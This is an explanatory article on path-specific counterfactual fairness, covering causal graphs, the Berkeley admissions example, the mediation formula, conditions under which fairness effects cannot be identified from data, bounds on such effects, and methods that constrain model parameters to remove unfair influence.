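# Path-specific counterfactual fairness when the effect cannot be computed from data: latent correction and bounds

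## Causal graphs, counterfactuals and fair and unfair paths

Path-specific counterfactual fairness is a standard for judging decisions about people, such as admissions, hiring and lending, whether a person or a computer program makes them. A sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, can influence a decision through several chains of causes, or paths, and people may regard some of these as legitimate and others as discriminatory. A decision meets the standard if it would have stayed the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different along the unfair paths only. Machine learning researchers developed the idea from about 2017, building on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. The standard is hard to apply mainly because nobody observes what would have happened, and it often cannot be computed from the data even when the paths are known.

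### Sex, department and admission at Berkeley

Most of this literature uses the same example, graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in fall 1973. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, report that of 4,526 applicants, the university admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. The figure for men should be 44.5%, since R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* gives 1,198 admissions among 2,691 men for the same dataset. The dataset covers only the six largest departments. For the whole graduate school, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, give 12,763 applicants to 101 departments and admission rates of 44.2% for men and 34.6% for women.

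A gap of 14 points looks like discrimination. Sorting the applicants by department changes the picture.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |

Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted nearly two thirds of their applicants. The other women applied to departments that rejected about two thirds or more of both male and female applicants. Peter Bickel and two colleagues analysed the full data in 1975 and concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within the groups. Chiappa and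 Gillam go further and attribute the whole dependence of admission on sex to department choice. The counts support this only roughly, since department A's admission rate was 20 percentage points higher for women than for men.

A causal graph expresses the explanation in a form that one can calculate with. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Let A stand for sex, M for the department and Y for the admission decision. The arrow A → M represents men and women choosing different departments, and M → Y represents some departments being more selective than others. A third arrow, A → Y, allows for committees that treat men and women in the same department differently. Sex can therefore affect the decision along two paths, the direct path A → Y and the path A → M → Y through the mediator M. Authors who use the example usually judge the direct path unfair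 and the path through department choice fair. Critics dispute this judgement, which cannot be derived from a graph.

A structural causal model adds the strength of each influence to the graph. It has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and an unobserved noise term. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, build a simplified model of Berkeley admissions with two kinds of department, arts and sciences. Each applicant has a noise term U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A woman applies to the sciences if her U is below 0.5, a man if his is below 0.7. The university admits 10% of arts applicants and 80% of science applicants, whatever their sex. Men's admission rate is then 59% and women's 45%, a gap of 14 points without any direct discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim contrast this with a university that ignores the department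 and raises men's chances by 14 points. The overall gap is the same, so a court that saw only admission rates by sex could not tell the two universities apart.

### Intervening and observing

Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving all the other equations alone. The result can differ from what one sees by selecting cases with that value, because of confounders, which are common causes of two variables. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) illustrates this with an invented system for firing teachers. The system fires 5.8% of the teachers whose pupils started the year at a low level and the same share of those whose pupils started at a high level. But the neighbourhood of the school affects both the pupils' level and the firing decision. The system would fire 13% of teachers if they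 all received low-level classes and about 4.4% if they all received high-level classes. The raw rates hide this difference because the teachers at greatest risk, those with low-level classes in rich neighbourhoods, are rare.

The statistician William Kruskal raised a related objection to Bickel's analysis of Berkeley. If a variable such as an applicant's state of residence affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission, comparing men and women within departments can mislead. Bhadane and colleagues suggest department-specific technical skill as another such variable. Neither is recorded in the data, so either would be a hidden confounder. Most later discussions of Berkeley nevertheless assume a Markovian model, in which the noise terms are independent of each other and there are therefore no hidden confounders.

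### Counterfactuals in three steps

An intervention on everyone yields a distribution of outcomes. A counterfactual asks about a particular case: what would this applicant's result have been, had she been a man? Pearl's procedure for answering has three steps, and a small invented model is enough to show them. Suppose an employer gives each applicant a rating Y that depends on sex A (1 for women, 0 for men) and on a test score M, with noise terms U and V:

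M = 70 − 10A + U

Y = 0.5M − 4A + V

A woman has a score of 65 and a rating of 30.

1. Abduction: infer her noise terms from her record. U = 65 − 60 = 5, and V = 30 − 32.5 + 4 = 1.5. These stand for everything about her that the equations leave out.
2. Action: set A to 0, in place of her actual value.
3. Prediction: solve the equations again with her own noise terms. Her score becomes 75 and her rating 37.5 + 1.5 = 39.

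So she would have received 39 instead of 30. Often a record does not fully determine the noise terms, and abduction then gives a probability distribution over them, as Kusner, Loftus and colleagues describe in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017).

To divide the nine points between the two paths, let M(a) be the score a person would have with A set to a, and Y(a, m) the rating with A set to a and the score set to m. In the nested counterfactual Y(a, M(a′)), A takes the value a in the equation for the rating, while the score is what it would have been under a′. For this woman, Y(0, M(1)) is 0.5 × 65 + 1.5 = 34, the rating she would get if the employer treated her as a man with her actual score. Four of the nine points therefore come from the direct path and five from the path through the test score.

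Averaging over people gives the standard definitions. Take a′ as the baseline value, here men, and a as the other value. In the version of Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, they are:

Direct effect = average of Y(a, M(a′)) − average of Y(a′, M(a′))

Indirect effect = average of Y(a′, M(a)) − average of Y(a′, M(a′))

Chiappa and Gillam had defined the indirect effect a year earlier as the average of Y(a, M(a)) minus the average of Y(a, M(a′)), which makes the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. This choice of definition matters in the Berkeley example but not in linear equations like the employer's.

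A path-specific effect measures how the outcome changes when the attribute A takes the value a along any chosen set of paths and keeps the baseline a′ along all others. Chiappa's example has a second mediator L, which depends on both A and M. Suppose the direct path and every path through M are unfair, while A → L → Y is fair. The counterfactual outcome is then Y(a, M(a), L(a′, M(a))), where L is computed from the baseline value of A but the changed value of M. The effect is the average of this outcome minus the average outcome with A at baseline along every path. In a linear model, this equals the change in A times the sum, over the unfair paths, of the product of the coefficients along each path.

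### The mediation formula

Y(a, M(a′)) is the admission outcome when the committee sees the applicant as a woman but the applicant chooses a department as a man would. No dataset contains this outcome, because no real applicant meets both conditions. Its average can still be derived from ordinary admission rates, given enough assumptions. The derivation for one mediator, which Chiappa and Gillam take from Pearl, starts from P(Y(a, M(a′)) = 1), the probability of admission in this mixed condition.

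1. Split the probability by department: Σₘ P(Y(a, M(a′)) = 1 | M(a′) = m) × P(M(a′) = m). This is plain probability theory and assumes nothing.
2. Replace M(a′) inside Y by m: Σₘ P(Y(a, m) = 1 | M(a′) = m) × P(M(a′) = m). The assumption is consistency: if a person would choose department m anyway, then setting the department to m changes nothing.
3. Drop the condition: Σₘ P(Y(a, m) = 1) × P(M(a′) = m). This requires Y(a, m) to be independent of M(a′), the cross-world independence assumption.
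4. Replace interventions by observed frequencies: Σₘ P(Y = 1 | A = a, M = m) × P(M = m | A = a′). This requires that there be no confounding among A, M and Y, and also positivity, meaning that people with A = a occur in every department that people with A = a′ choose.

The last expression is the mediation formula. Its oddest assumption is cross-world independence, which links a person's result as a woman with the same person's choice as a man. No experiment can produce both for one person, so none can test the assumption directly. A Markovian model implies it, because Y(a, m) varies only with the noise in the admission decision, M(a′) varies only with the noise in department choice, and the two noise terms are independent. If the data include a confounder of M and Y, we can apply the same steps within each of its values and average the results. If the confounder is hidden, the data in general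 do not determine the answer.

Under the Markovian assumption, the formula can be computed from the data for the six departments. Weighting the women's admission rates by the men's department choices gives 51.6%, compared with the men's actual rate of 44.5%, so the direct effect of being a woman is about 7 points in women's favour. Nearly all of this effect comes from department A, where only 108 women applied. The indirect effect is about −14 points under Chiappa's 2019 definition and about −21 under the 2018 definition. Only the −21 adds to the direct effect of +7 to give the observed gap of −14.

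In a passage that Bhadane and colleagues quote, Pearl imagined a different experiment in which the women keep their department preferences and change only the sex on the application form. Weighting the men's admission rate in each department by the women's choices gives 30.2%, against the women's actual 30.4%, so the direct effect is close to zero. Both calculations are correct, but they hold different applicants' choices fixed, which can heavily affect the size of a direct effect. A claim that Berkeley had "no direct effect" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whose choices it holds fixed.

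### Where two standards of fairness disagree

Kusner and colleagues turned counterfactuals into a definition of fairness for a predictor Ŷ, the output of a decision program. Let X be a person's other observed attributes. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every record x and a, every possible output y and every alternative value a′,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

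Both sides refer to the same people, those with the record x and a, and differ only in the imagined value of A. The change spreads to everything A influences, so every path from the attribute to the decision counts as unfair.

In Chiappa's formulation, path-specific counterfactual fairness requires a decision to stay the same when the attribute is changed only along the unfair paths. For example, a decision about a woman who applied to Berkeley is fair if it would have been the same had the committee treated her as a man and her department stayed the same. Kusner and colleagues had already sketched a similar variant in their supplement, motivated by the Berkeley case. They accepted the path through department choice because they considered that choice to be under the applicant's control.

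Plečko and Bareinboim's example of a university without direct discrimination passes one of the two standards and fails the other. Women who applied to an arts department there have a 10% chance of admission. Abduction places their noise term U between 0.5 and 1, since women with a lower value would have applied to the sciences. If their sex is changed along both paths, the two fifths with U below 0.7 would have applied to the sciences, with an 80% chance of admission, and the rest would still have a 10% chance. The average is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38%, well above 10%, so the university fails the standard of Kusner and colleagues. If their sex is changed only along the direct path, these women still apply to the arts and their chance stays at 10%, so the university passes the path-specific standard.

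Bhadane and colleagues prove that, in the Berkeley graph, counterfactual fairness in Kusner's sense implies equal overall admission rates for men and women. A university with impartial departments therefore fails this criterion whenever men's and women's different choices of department lead to different overall rates. They also show that, without hidden confounders, testing the path-dependent variant in Kusner's supplement amounts to checking whether men and women have equal admission rates within each department.

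### Populations, subgroups and individuals

Plečko and Bareinboim use a single formula for effects on the whole population, a subgroup or one person. For each possible person, represented by a set of noise terms u, they take the difference between the two imagined outcomes. They then average these differences with weights P(u | E), where E is the evidence that picks out the people of interest. With no evidence, the result is the average effect over the population. With E = "is a woman", it is the average over women, and each further fact, such as the department, narrows the group. A path-specific effect computed for people who share stated facts is called a path-specific counterfactual effect.

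An average can hide opposite effects. In Pearl's version of the experiment, the average effect for women at Berkeley was almost zero, but women in department A had an advantage of 20 points and those in department E had a disadvantage of about 4. Kusner and colleagues object to any standard that limits only the average effect, because that average could be zero even if half of the people faced strong discrimination and the other half received strong favour.

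An individual's counterfactual also cannot be found by looking up a similar person of the other sex. Kusner and colleagues give the example X = A + U, with a decision that depends only on U. Someone with A = 1 and X = 5 has U = 4, while someone with A = 0 and X = 5 has U = 5. They have the same X but receive different decisions, even though changing either person's A would not change that person's decision. Seeing this requires knowing U, which no dataset contains. According to *Fair Enough?* (2023), averaging can hide less when groups are defined more narrowly, but the effect is then more likely to require modelling assumptions in addition to observational data.

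## Why data alone may not fix an effect: results from 1994 to 2013

The mediation formula gives an answer for Berkeley only because the model is assumed to be Markovian. Under weaker assumptions, or for a different question, the same admissions records can be compatible with many answers. An effect is identified if the causal graph and the distribution of the observed data allow only one value for it. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, define this as a requirement that all models with the same graph and the same observed distribution give the same effect. Two such models with different effects are therefore enough to prove that an effect is not identified. Collecting more records of the same kind does not help, because both models give the same distribution for those records.

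Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, give the example of Bob, who goes to 90% of the parties Ann attends and stays away from 90% of those she misses. One evening both are absent, and the question is how likely Bob would have been to go if Ann had gone. If he misses her parties only when he is ill or busy, Balke and Pearl put the answer at 90%. If he misses them only when he is angry with her, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, the answer is 100%, because he would have gone to the party without her had he been angry. Both explanations fit the same attendance records, so the records cannot show which answer is right.

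Later work traced such failures to a few graph patterns, and *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) lists three that matter for fairness. The bow graph contains a hidden confounder, the w graph arises when a question concerns people with a known outcome, and the kite graph contains a variable that would have to take two values at once. A randomised experiment would determine the effect in the bow graph, but no experiment would do so in the other two.

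### Hidden confounders: the bow graph

The bow graph consists of an arrow X → Y and a hidden common cause of X and Y. Suppose X is whether an applicant took a preparatory course and Y is whether a university admits her. Her family's support might affect both, and the university has no record of it.

Shpitser and Pearl use two models to prove that the effect of X on Y is not identified. In both, the hidden cause U is a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and X always equals U. In the first model, Y is 1 if U and X differ and 0 if they are equal. In the second, Y is always 0. Because U and X never differ, the two models produce the same data, in which X is 0 for half of the people and 1 for the rest, and Y is 0 for everyone. But if we set X to 1 for everyone, Y becomes 1 in the first model for the half whose U is 0, while in the second it stays 0 for everyone.

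Balke and Pearl developed a way to find out how much such models can differ. Noise terms can be arbitrarily complicated, but for any one person the noise only determines which rule turns X into Y. If both variables are binary, there are just four possible rules.

| Type of applicant | Y without the course (X = 0) | Y with the course (X = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Never admitted | 0 | 0 |
| Helped | 0 | 1 |
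| Harmed | 1 | 0 |
| Always admitted | 1 | 1 |

A response-function variable records which rule applies to a given person. It can replace the original noise term without loss, and it has a known, finite number of values. That number grows quickly with the number of causes. A binary variable with two binary causes has 16 possible rules, and one with three has 256.

In the bow graph, the hidden confounder may make some types more likely than others to take the course. The unknowns are therefore eight probabilities, one for each combination of X and type. Suppose the data are as follows, where x0 and x1 stand for X = 0 and X = 1, and likewise for Y:

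P(x0, y0) = 0.30, P(x0, y1) = 0.20, P(x1, y0) = 0.15, P(x1, y1) = 0.35

Each of these four cells mixes two types of applicant. Those who skipped the course and were rejected (0.30) are either helped or never admitted, and those who skipped it and were admitted (0.20) are either harmed or always admitted. Those who took it and were rejected (0.15) are either harmed or never admitted, and those who took it and were admitted (0.35) are either helped or always admitted. The effect of the course on the admission rate is the share of helped applicants minus the share of harmed ones.

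The upper bound comes from assigning as many people as the data permit to the helped type and none to the harmed type, which gives 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65. The opposite assignment gives the lower bound, −(0.20 + 0.15) = −0.35, so the effect lies in [−0.35, 0.65]. These bounds are tight, meaning that for each one, some model fits the data and attains it. In larger problems, a computer finds these assignments. Both the effect and the constraints are sums of the unknown probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard algorithms can solve to the true optimum. Balke and Pearl warn that some counterfactual questions lead to products of unknowns instead. An algorithm may then stop at a local optimum and give false bounds.

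The width of the range is always 1. Each cell contains exactly one type that counts towards the effect, either helped or harmed, and this type can make up any share of the cell, from none to all. Each cell therefore adds its own probability to the width, and the four probabilities sum to 1. Without data the effect could be anywhere between −1 and 1, so the data halve the range. But the range always includes zero, so data from a bow graph alone can never prove that X has any effect. In the example, the university admitted 70% of those who took the course and 40% of those who did not. The difference of 30 points is the effect of the course only if there is no hidden confounder.

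Additional variables can narrow the range a great deal. Balke and Pearl's own program was for a graph with an instrument, a variable that affects X but is otherwise unconnected to Y and its hidden causes. They illustrate it with a fictitious lawsuit in which a company mails free samples of an antacid to a random 10% of households in a city. People who received the sample took the antacid less often than others (31% against 64%) and developed more ulcers (81% against 36%). People who took the antacid had more ulcers than those who did not, but this could be because people with discomfort before an ulcer were more likely to take it. The program places the effect of taking the antacid on the risk of an ulcer between −23 and −15 percentage points, so the antacid is beneficial on average, whatever the hidden confounders are.

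Some graphs allow an exact answer despite a hidden confounder. If X affects Y only through a recorded mediator, and the hidden cause does not affect the mediator directly, one can compute the effect of X on Y by combining the effect of X on the mediator with the effect of the mediator on Y. Shpitser and Pearl give an algorithm that finds a formula for the effect of an intervention whenever the graph permits one. It fails only if the graph contains a hedge, the simplest of which is the bow graph. In a hedge, hidden common causes link the variable being changed to variables further down the path to the outcome.

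### Conditioning on a person's outcome: the w graph

The plaintiff in Balke and Pearl's lawsuit received the sample, took the antacid and developed an ulcer. The defence points out that the antacid lowers the average risk of an ulcer by at least 15 percentage points. But the same invented data imply that at most 7% of people with the plaintiff's history would have developed an ulcer without taking it, so the antacid caused the ulcer in at least 93% of them. The two results are consistent because people with this history make up only 1.4% of the population.

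A rejected applicant who complains of discrimination asks the same type of question as the plaintiff. Let S be the sensitive attribute, with values s0 and s1, and let Y be the decision. (The attribute has been called A until now, but A will later denote a mediator.) Suppose there is no hidden confounder, and 40% of applicants with s0 and 70% of those with s1 are accepted. The average effect of S is then identified and equals 30 percentage points. What share of the applicants refused under s0 would have been accepted under s1?

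We can find the answer using the four types from the bow graph. Let h be the share of all applicants who would be refused under s0 but accepted under s1.

1. Acceptance under s1 is 0.7, so 0.7 − h would be accepted under both values.
2. Acceptance under s0 is 0.4, so 0.4 − (0.7 − h) = h − 0.3 would be accepted under s0 only. This cannot be negative, so h is at least 0.3.
3. Refusals under s0 are 0.6 in total, so h is at most 0.6.

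Dividing by the 0.6 of applicants who are refused under s0 shows that between 50% and 100% of them would be accepted under s1. At the lower end, changing s0 to s1 would harm nobody. At the upper end, it would help every refused applicant, but 30% of all applicants would lose their acceptance. The average effect is 30 percentage points in both cases.

An experiment that assigned S at random would only confirm the 40% and the 70%. Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, explain the obstacle with a graph that contains both the actual and the hypothetical world. Each world has its own S and its own Y, but the two Ys share the same noise term because they belong to the same person. The arrows from the two Ss and from the shared noise form a W. Experiments show the distribution of Y in each world separately, but the applicant's question is about how the two Ys are jointly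 distributed.

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) had proved this with two models. In both, the outcome is 1 for two thirds of people under s0 and for one third under s1. In the first model, changing S reverses everybody's outcome. In the second, a third of people have outcome 1 under both values of S, a third have 0 under both, and the remaining third go from 1 under s0 to 0 under s1. Every possible experiment has the same result in both models, but they disagree about the people whose outcome is 0 under s0. Under s1, all of them would have outcome 1 in the first model and none of them would in the second.

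An additional assumption can give an exact answer. Monotonicity means that the change never works in the opposite direction, so here nobody accepted under s0 would be refused under s1, and the share is exactly 50%. In the party example, it means that Bob is never spiteful, a constraint Balke and Pearl mention as a possible addition. The probability that he would have come is then 89%, slightly less than their 90%, because his absence on an evening without Ann is weak evidence that he was unable to attend.

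Monotonicity was also an unstated assumption in Plečko and Bareinboim's invented university. The equation for department choice there implies that anyone who would choose the sciences as a woman would also choose them as a man. Exactly two fifths of the women in arts departments would therefore have switched to the sciences as men, giving the whole group an average admission chance of 38%. The application rates alone allow any share from two fifths to all of them, and so any average chance from 38% to 80%. The university fails the standard of Kusner and colleagues in every case, but the data do not determine by how much. The example also shows that the w graph can arise without conditioning on the decision, since conditioning on a mediator that the imagined change would affect is enough.

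Effects that condition only on the attribute are easier to compute. Shpitser and Pearl note that, for a binary attribute, observational and experimental data together are always enough to compute how people with s0 would have fared on average under s1. The average outcome for everyone under s1 combines the average for people who have s1, which is observed, with the average for people who have s0, so simple algebra gives the latter.

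The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that researchers should avoid counterfactuals altogether, since nobody can test them directly. Shpitser and Pearl reply that only an analysis of counterfactuals can separate the testable ones from the rest and show which assumptions would make the others testable. They give a complete algorithm for the first task. For the second, they point out that every counterfactual is identified in linear models. This addresses Dawid's objection, but it is little help to a rejected applicant, because a yes-or-no decision is not a linear function of its causes.

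### Witness variables: the kite graph

A path-specific effect can be unidentified even for a whole population and without any hidden confounder. Avin and colleagues illustrate this with AZT, a drug against AIDS that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. In the paper's graph, the drug, the pneumonia and both treatments affect survival directly, but the headaches do not. The effect of AZT on survival is identified when the influence of the painkillers is held at what it would have been without AZT, but not when the influence of the antibiotics is held that way. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so the second effect requires pneumonia to take its value under AZT on the direct path and its value without AZT on the path through the antibiotics.

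Pneumonia is a witness variable here, meaning that it lies on both a chosen path and a path that was not chosen. The problem arises if the two paths share the stretch from the attribute to the witness and then diverge, forming a graph that looks like a kite on a string. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a "recanting witness", after a person who changes his story. Two paths that meet at a variable and continue together cause no problem, because the variable then needs only one value. The criterion therefore does not apply to Chiappa's example with two mediators, in which fair and unfair paths come together at L.

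A numerical example shows what is missing. Let S be sex, W whether an applicant took advanced mathematics at school, A whether she scored high on an entrance test, and Y admission. The arrows are S → W, W → A, W → Y and A → Y. Suppose the university considers direct credit for the course fair but the influence of the course through the test unfair. The unfair path is then S → W → A → Y, while W → Y stays at baseline, and W is the witness. The model is Markovian, with these probabilities:

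- P(W = 1) is 0.4 under s0 and 0.7 under s1.
- P(A = 1) is 0.2 if W = 0 and 0.8 if W = 1.
- P(Y = 1) is 0.1 with neither course nor high score, 0.3 with a high score only, 0.2 with the course only, and 0.9 with both.

Applicants fall into four groups according to whether they would take the course under each value of S. Let q be the share who would take it under s1 but not under s0. Given q, the other three shares follow from the 0.4 and the 0.7.

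| Course under s0 | Course under s1 | Share of applicants | Admission at baseline | Admission with the unfair path changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.6 − q | 14% | 14% |
| No | Yes | q | 14% | 26% |
| Yes | No | q − 0.3 | 76% | 34% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 − q | 76% | 76% |

Take the second row. With the unfair path changed, these applicants have the test results of people who took the course, so 80% of them score high. The university still treats them as people without the course and admits 30% of the high scorers and 10% of the others. The admission rate is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26, compared with 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14 at baseline. This group gains 12 points. By the same reasoning the group in the third row loses 42, and nothing changes for the others. The path-specific effect is therefore

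0.12q − 0.42(q − 0.3) = 0.126 − 0.30q.

No share can be negative, so q lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and the effect lies between −0.054 and 0.036. The data therefore do not show whether the unfair path raises or lowers admissions under s1, even though the total effect of S is identified, at 18.6 points. Two different assumptions fit the data perfectly but give different effects. Under monotonicity, nobody who takes the course under s0 would give it up under s1, so q = 0.3 and the effect is 0.036. If the two course choices of the same person are instead independent, then q = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, the effect is zero, and the university appears to be fair on average.

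The range is much narrower than in the bow graph because only the group shares are unknown, and they matter only as far as the gains and losses differ in size. A high score raises the chance of admission by 20 points for applicants without the course and by 70 points for those with it. If it added the same amount for everyone, q would cancel out of the formula and the effect would be identified. This is why linear models don't have this problem, as Avin and colleagues remark. In a linear model without interactions, a cause adds the same amount whatever the values of the other causes.

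Their proof for the general case builds on the two models from the w graph. They use the outcome of those models as the witness R and add a variable V that copies R. The final outcome Y is 1 if R or V is 1, and otherwise a fair coin decides it. The two models give different results when Y receives R's value under one value of S directly and R's value under the other through V. In the model where changing S reverses everybody's R, one of the two is always 1, so Y is always 1. In the other model, a third of people have R = 0 under both values of S and depend on the coin, so Y is 1 with probability 5/6. Again, no experiment can tell the models apart. Avin and colleagues also prove the converse for Markovian models, that the path-specific effect is identified if there is no recanting witness.

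### The recanting-district test

Real applications often combine several mediators with hidden confounders. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2013) extended the criterion of Avin and colleagues to such graphs. Its test replaces the single witness with a district, a set of variables linked by hidden confounders, directly or in a chain. The test works as follows for one sensitive attribute S and a decision Y.

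1. Remove S from the graph and keep Y and every variable from which a directed path leads to Y.
2. Sort these variables into districts. A variable without a hidden confounder is a district of its own.
3. For each district, look at the arrows that lead into it from S and at the paths to Y that start with them. If one of these paths is chosen and another is not, the district is recanting.

If there is a recanting district, the path-specific effect cannot be computed even from the results of all possible experiments, for the same reason as in the w graph. The variables of a district share noise, so one has to know how they behave together when S is s0 for some of them and s1 for others. An experiment can only set S to one value for the whole district. The kite graph is the special case in which the district contains only W.

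If no district is recanting, experiments can determine the effect, and observational data can determine it exactly when they can determine the total effect of S on Y. Shpitser's method starts from the formula for the total effect, which multiplies one factor per district and sums the product over the values of the mediators. The method then sets S to s1 in the factors for districts that S enters along chosen paths, and to s0 in the factors for districts that S enters along other paths. With one mediator and no hidden confounder, the result is the mediation formula.

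An effect can sometimes be identified despite hidden confounders. In Shpitser's example, patients take an HIV drug over two months. The drug can be toxic, and patients do not always take it as prescribed. Their general health, which is unmeasured, affects both toxicity and survival. Shpitser asks how much of the drug's effect on survival runs through adherence. Toxicity in both months and survival form one district, but every arrow from the drug into that district starts a path that was not chosen. Adherence in each month is a separate district. The effect is therefore identified. If general health also affected adherence in the second month, that month's adherence would join the district containing toxicity and survival, and the district would become recanting.

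The test assumes that a structural causal model with the given graph is correct. This includes independence assumptions across worlds, like the one behind the mediation formula. Shpitser calls these assumptions untestable and advises researchers to justify them from subject knowledge or check how much the results change when they fail. The test also covers only effects on a population. For people with a given record, the w graph can also prevent a path-specific counterfactual effect from being computed from data. Wu and colleagues later extended Balke and Pearl's program to handle all three patterns together.

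Applying the test to Berkeley makes Kruskal's objection precise. Without a hidden confounder, department choice and the admission decision are separate districts, and the direct effect of sex is identified. If the applicant's state of residence is a hidden confounder that affects both, they form a single district. Sex then enters that district along the direct path, which is part of the effect being measured, and along the path through department choice, which is not. The total effect of sex is still the observed gap of 14 points, provided that sex itself has no hidden confounder. But even if researchers could assign both sex and department at random, they could not determine how much of the gap is due to the committees and how much to the applicants' choices.

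## Constraining a model's parameters: methods from 2017 onward

If an unfair effect is identified, researchers can estimate it from data and try to remove it from future decisions. Hiding the sensitive attribute from a decision program is not enough, because marital status, a postcode or a name can carry its influence. In 2017, three research groups published parameter-constraint methods as alternatives. These methods restrict the values of a model's parameters so that the unfair influence disappears or becomes small.

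### Rewriting past decisions

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, use the example of a bank's loan decisions, which an applicant's race can affect directly, through income, or through zip code. They define direct discrimination as the effect along the direct path, and indirect discrimination as the effect along all paths through variables whose use cannot be justified, in this case zip code. They treat the path through income as fair. They find discrimination if either effect, in either direction, changes the probability of a favourable decision by more than a threshold τ. They set τ at 5 percentage points, a figure they attribute to British sex discrimination legislation of 1975.

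Their method removes discrimination from the historical data before anyone trains a program on them:

1. Estimate the causal graph and, for each variable, a table of its probabilities given its direct causes.
2. Replace only the decision's table. The new probabilities must bring both effects down to τ while changing the joint distribution of all variables as little as possible, measured by the sum of squared differences. The effects are linear in the entries of this table, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve efficiently.
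3. Generate a new dataset from the altered model and train any classifier on it.

The group tested this on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of American records for predicting whether a person has a high income. The direct effect of sex was 2.5 points, but the effect through marital status was 17.5 points. The method reduced the latter to 4.9 points, just under the threshold. Classifiers trained on the altered data predicted income with 80.5% accuracy, and the effect through marital status in their predictions was about 4 points. A rival method, which altered the other attributes and left the decisions unchanged, reduced this effect to 5.0 points in the training data, but it was 16.7 points in the predictions, probably because the classifiers were trained on altered attributes and then applied to people with unaltered ones.

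When a witness variable makes the indirect effect unidentified, Zhang and colleagues delete arrows into the decision until the problem disappears. In the earlier example of the mathematics course and the entrance test, the university would have to ignore the test. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, call this "redefining success", since a model without the arrow no longer describes reality. Their objection is strongest for outcomes nobody controls, such as reoffending. A university that stops using the test removes the path, but it also loses the test's information about applicants.

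### Cancelling the influence of a proxy

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) separates the sensitive attribute from its proxies, because an employer can change the name on an application but nobody can change an applicant's race in an experiment. A proxy is a variable that the attribute influences and that should not affect the prediction, such as a name or the language spoken at home. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory, such as department choice at Berkeley. An analyst who works with resolving variables distrusts every path from the attribute to the prediction unless it passes through one of them, while an analyst who works with proxies accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy.

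A prediction R is free of proxy discrimination if its distribution stays the same whatever value an intervention gives to the proxy P. In a linear model, one can achieve this by cancellation. Let X be another input, which depends on the sensitive attribute S, the proxy and noise N:

X = αS + βP + N

R = λ₁P + λ₂X = (λ₁ + λ₂β)P + λ₂(αS + N)

The proxy has no influence if λ₁ = −λ₂β, which leaves R = λ₂(X − βP). Suppose referees give applicants with foreign-sounding names 5 points less than they otherwise would, so β = −5. The program must add 5 points back for these applicants, which it can only do if it has the name as an input. Without the name, it would pass on the referees' penalty in full.

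β is hard to find, because regressing X on P gives the wrong value when S affects both, as it does here. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data can determine in general whether a prediction depends on the attribute along a path without a resolving variable. Their procedure requires a known graph and equations of a suitable form, and they did not test it in experiments. It also labels variables. A full treatment would instead judge each path, which they describe as "tedious in practice".

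### Fair inference on outcomes

Nabi and Shpitser's method, known as FIO, does work with paths. It looks for a "fair world", a probability distribution that is as close as possible to that of the data but in which the unfair path-specific effect lies within a small range. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With a finite dataset, this becomes a maximum likelihood problem. Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the parameters α under which the observed data are most probable. FIO adds a condition:

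maximise L(data; α) subject to ε₁ ≤ g(data; α) ≤ ε₂

Here L is the likelihood, g is an estimate of the unfair effect, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the limits of the tolerated range. For the direct effect with a single mediator M, g can be the mediation formula, averaged over baseline variables C such as age. The formula uses two fitted models, one for the outcome Y and one for M, and the constraint can change both.

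That creates a problem for prediction, because new applicants come from the actual world. Suppose the fitted outcome model favours men by 10 points among applicants with a degree and women by 10 points among those without. If half of the women have a degree under the constrained mediator model, the direct effect in the fair world is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, which satisfies the constraint. But if 70% of the women who actually apply have a degree, the direct effect is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points, so the constraint fails in the actual world.

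FIO therefore uses a new applicant's actual values only for variables whose distribution is the same in both worlds. Nothing determines what degree a particular applicant would have had in the fair world, so FIO averages over the possibilities:

prediction = Σₘ E*(Y | S, m, C) × p*(m | S, C)

The asterisks mark the constrained models. These models give the same prediction to everyone with the same sex and baseline variables, with or without a degree, even though the path through the degree is fair. Nabi and Shpitser consider some loss of information unavoidable, because using all the information as effectively as possible produces the discrimination.

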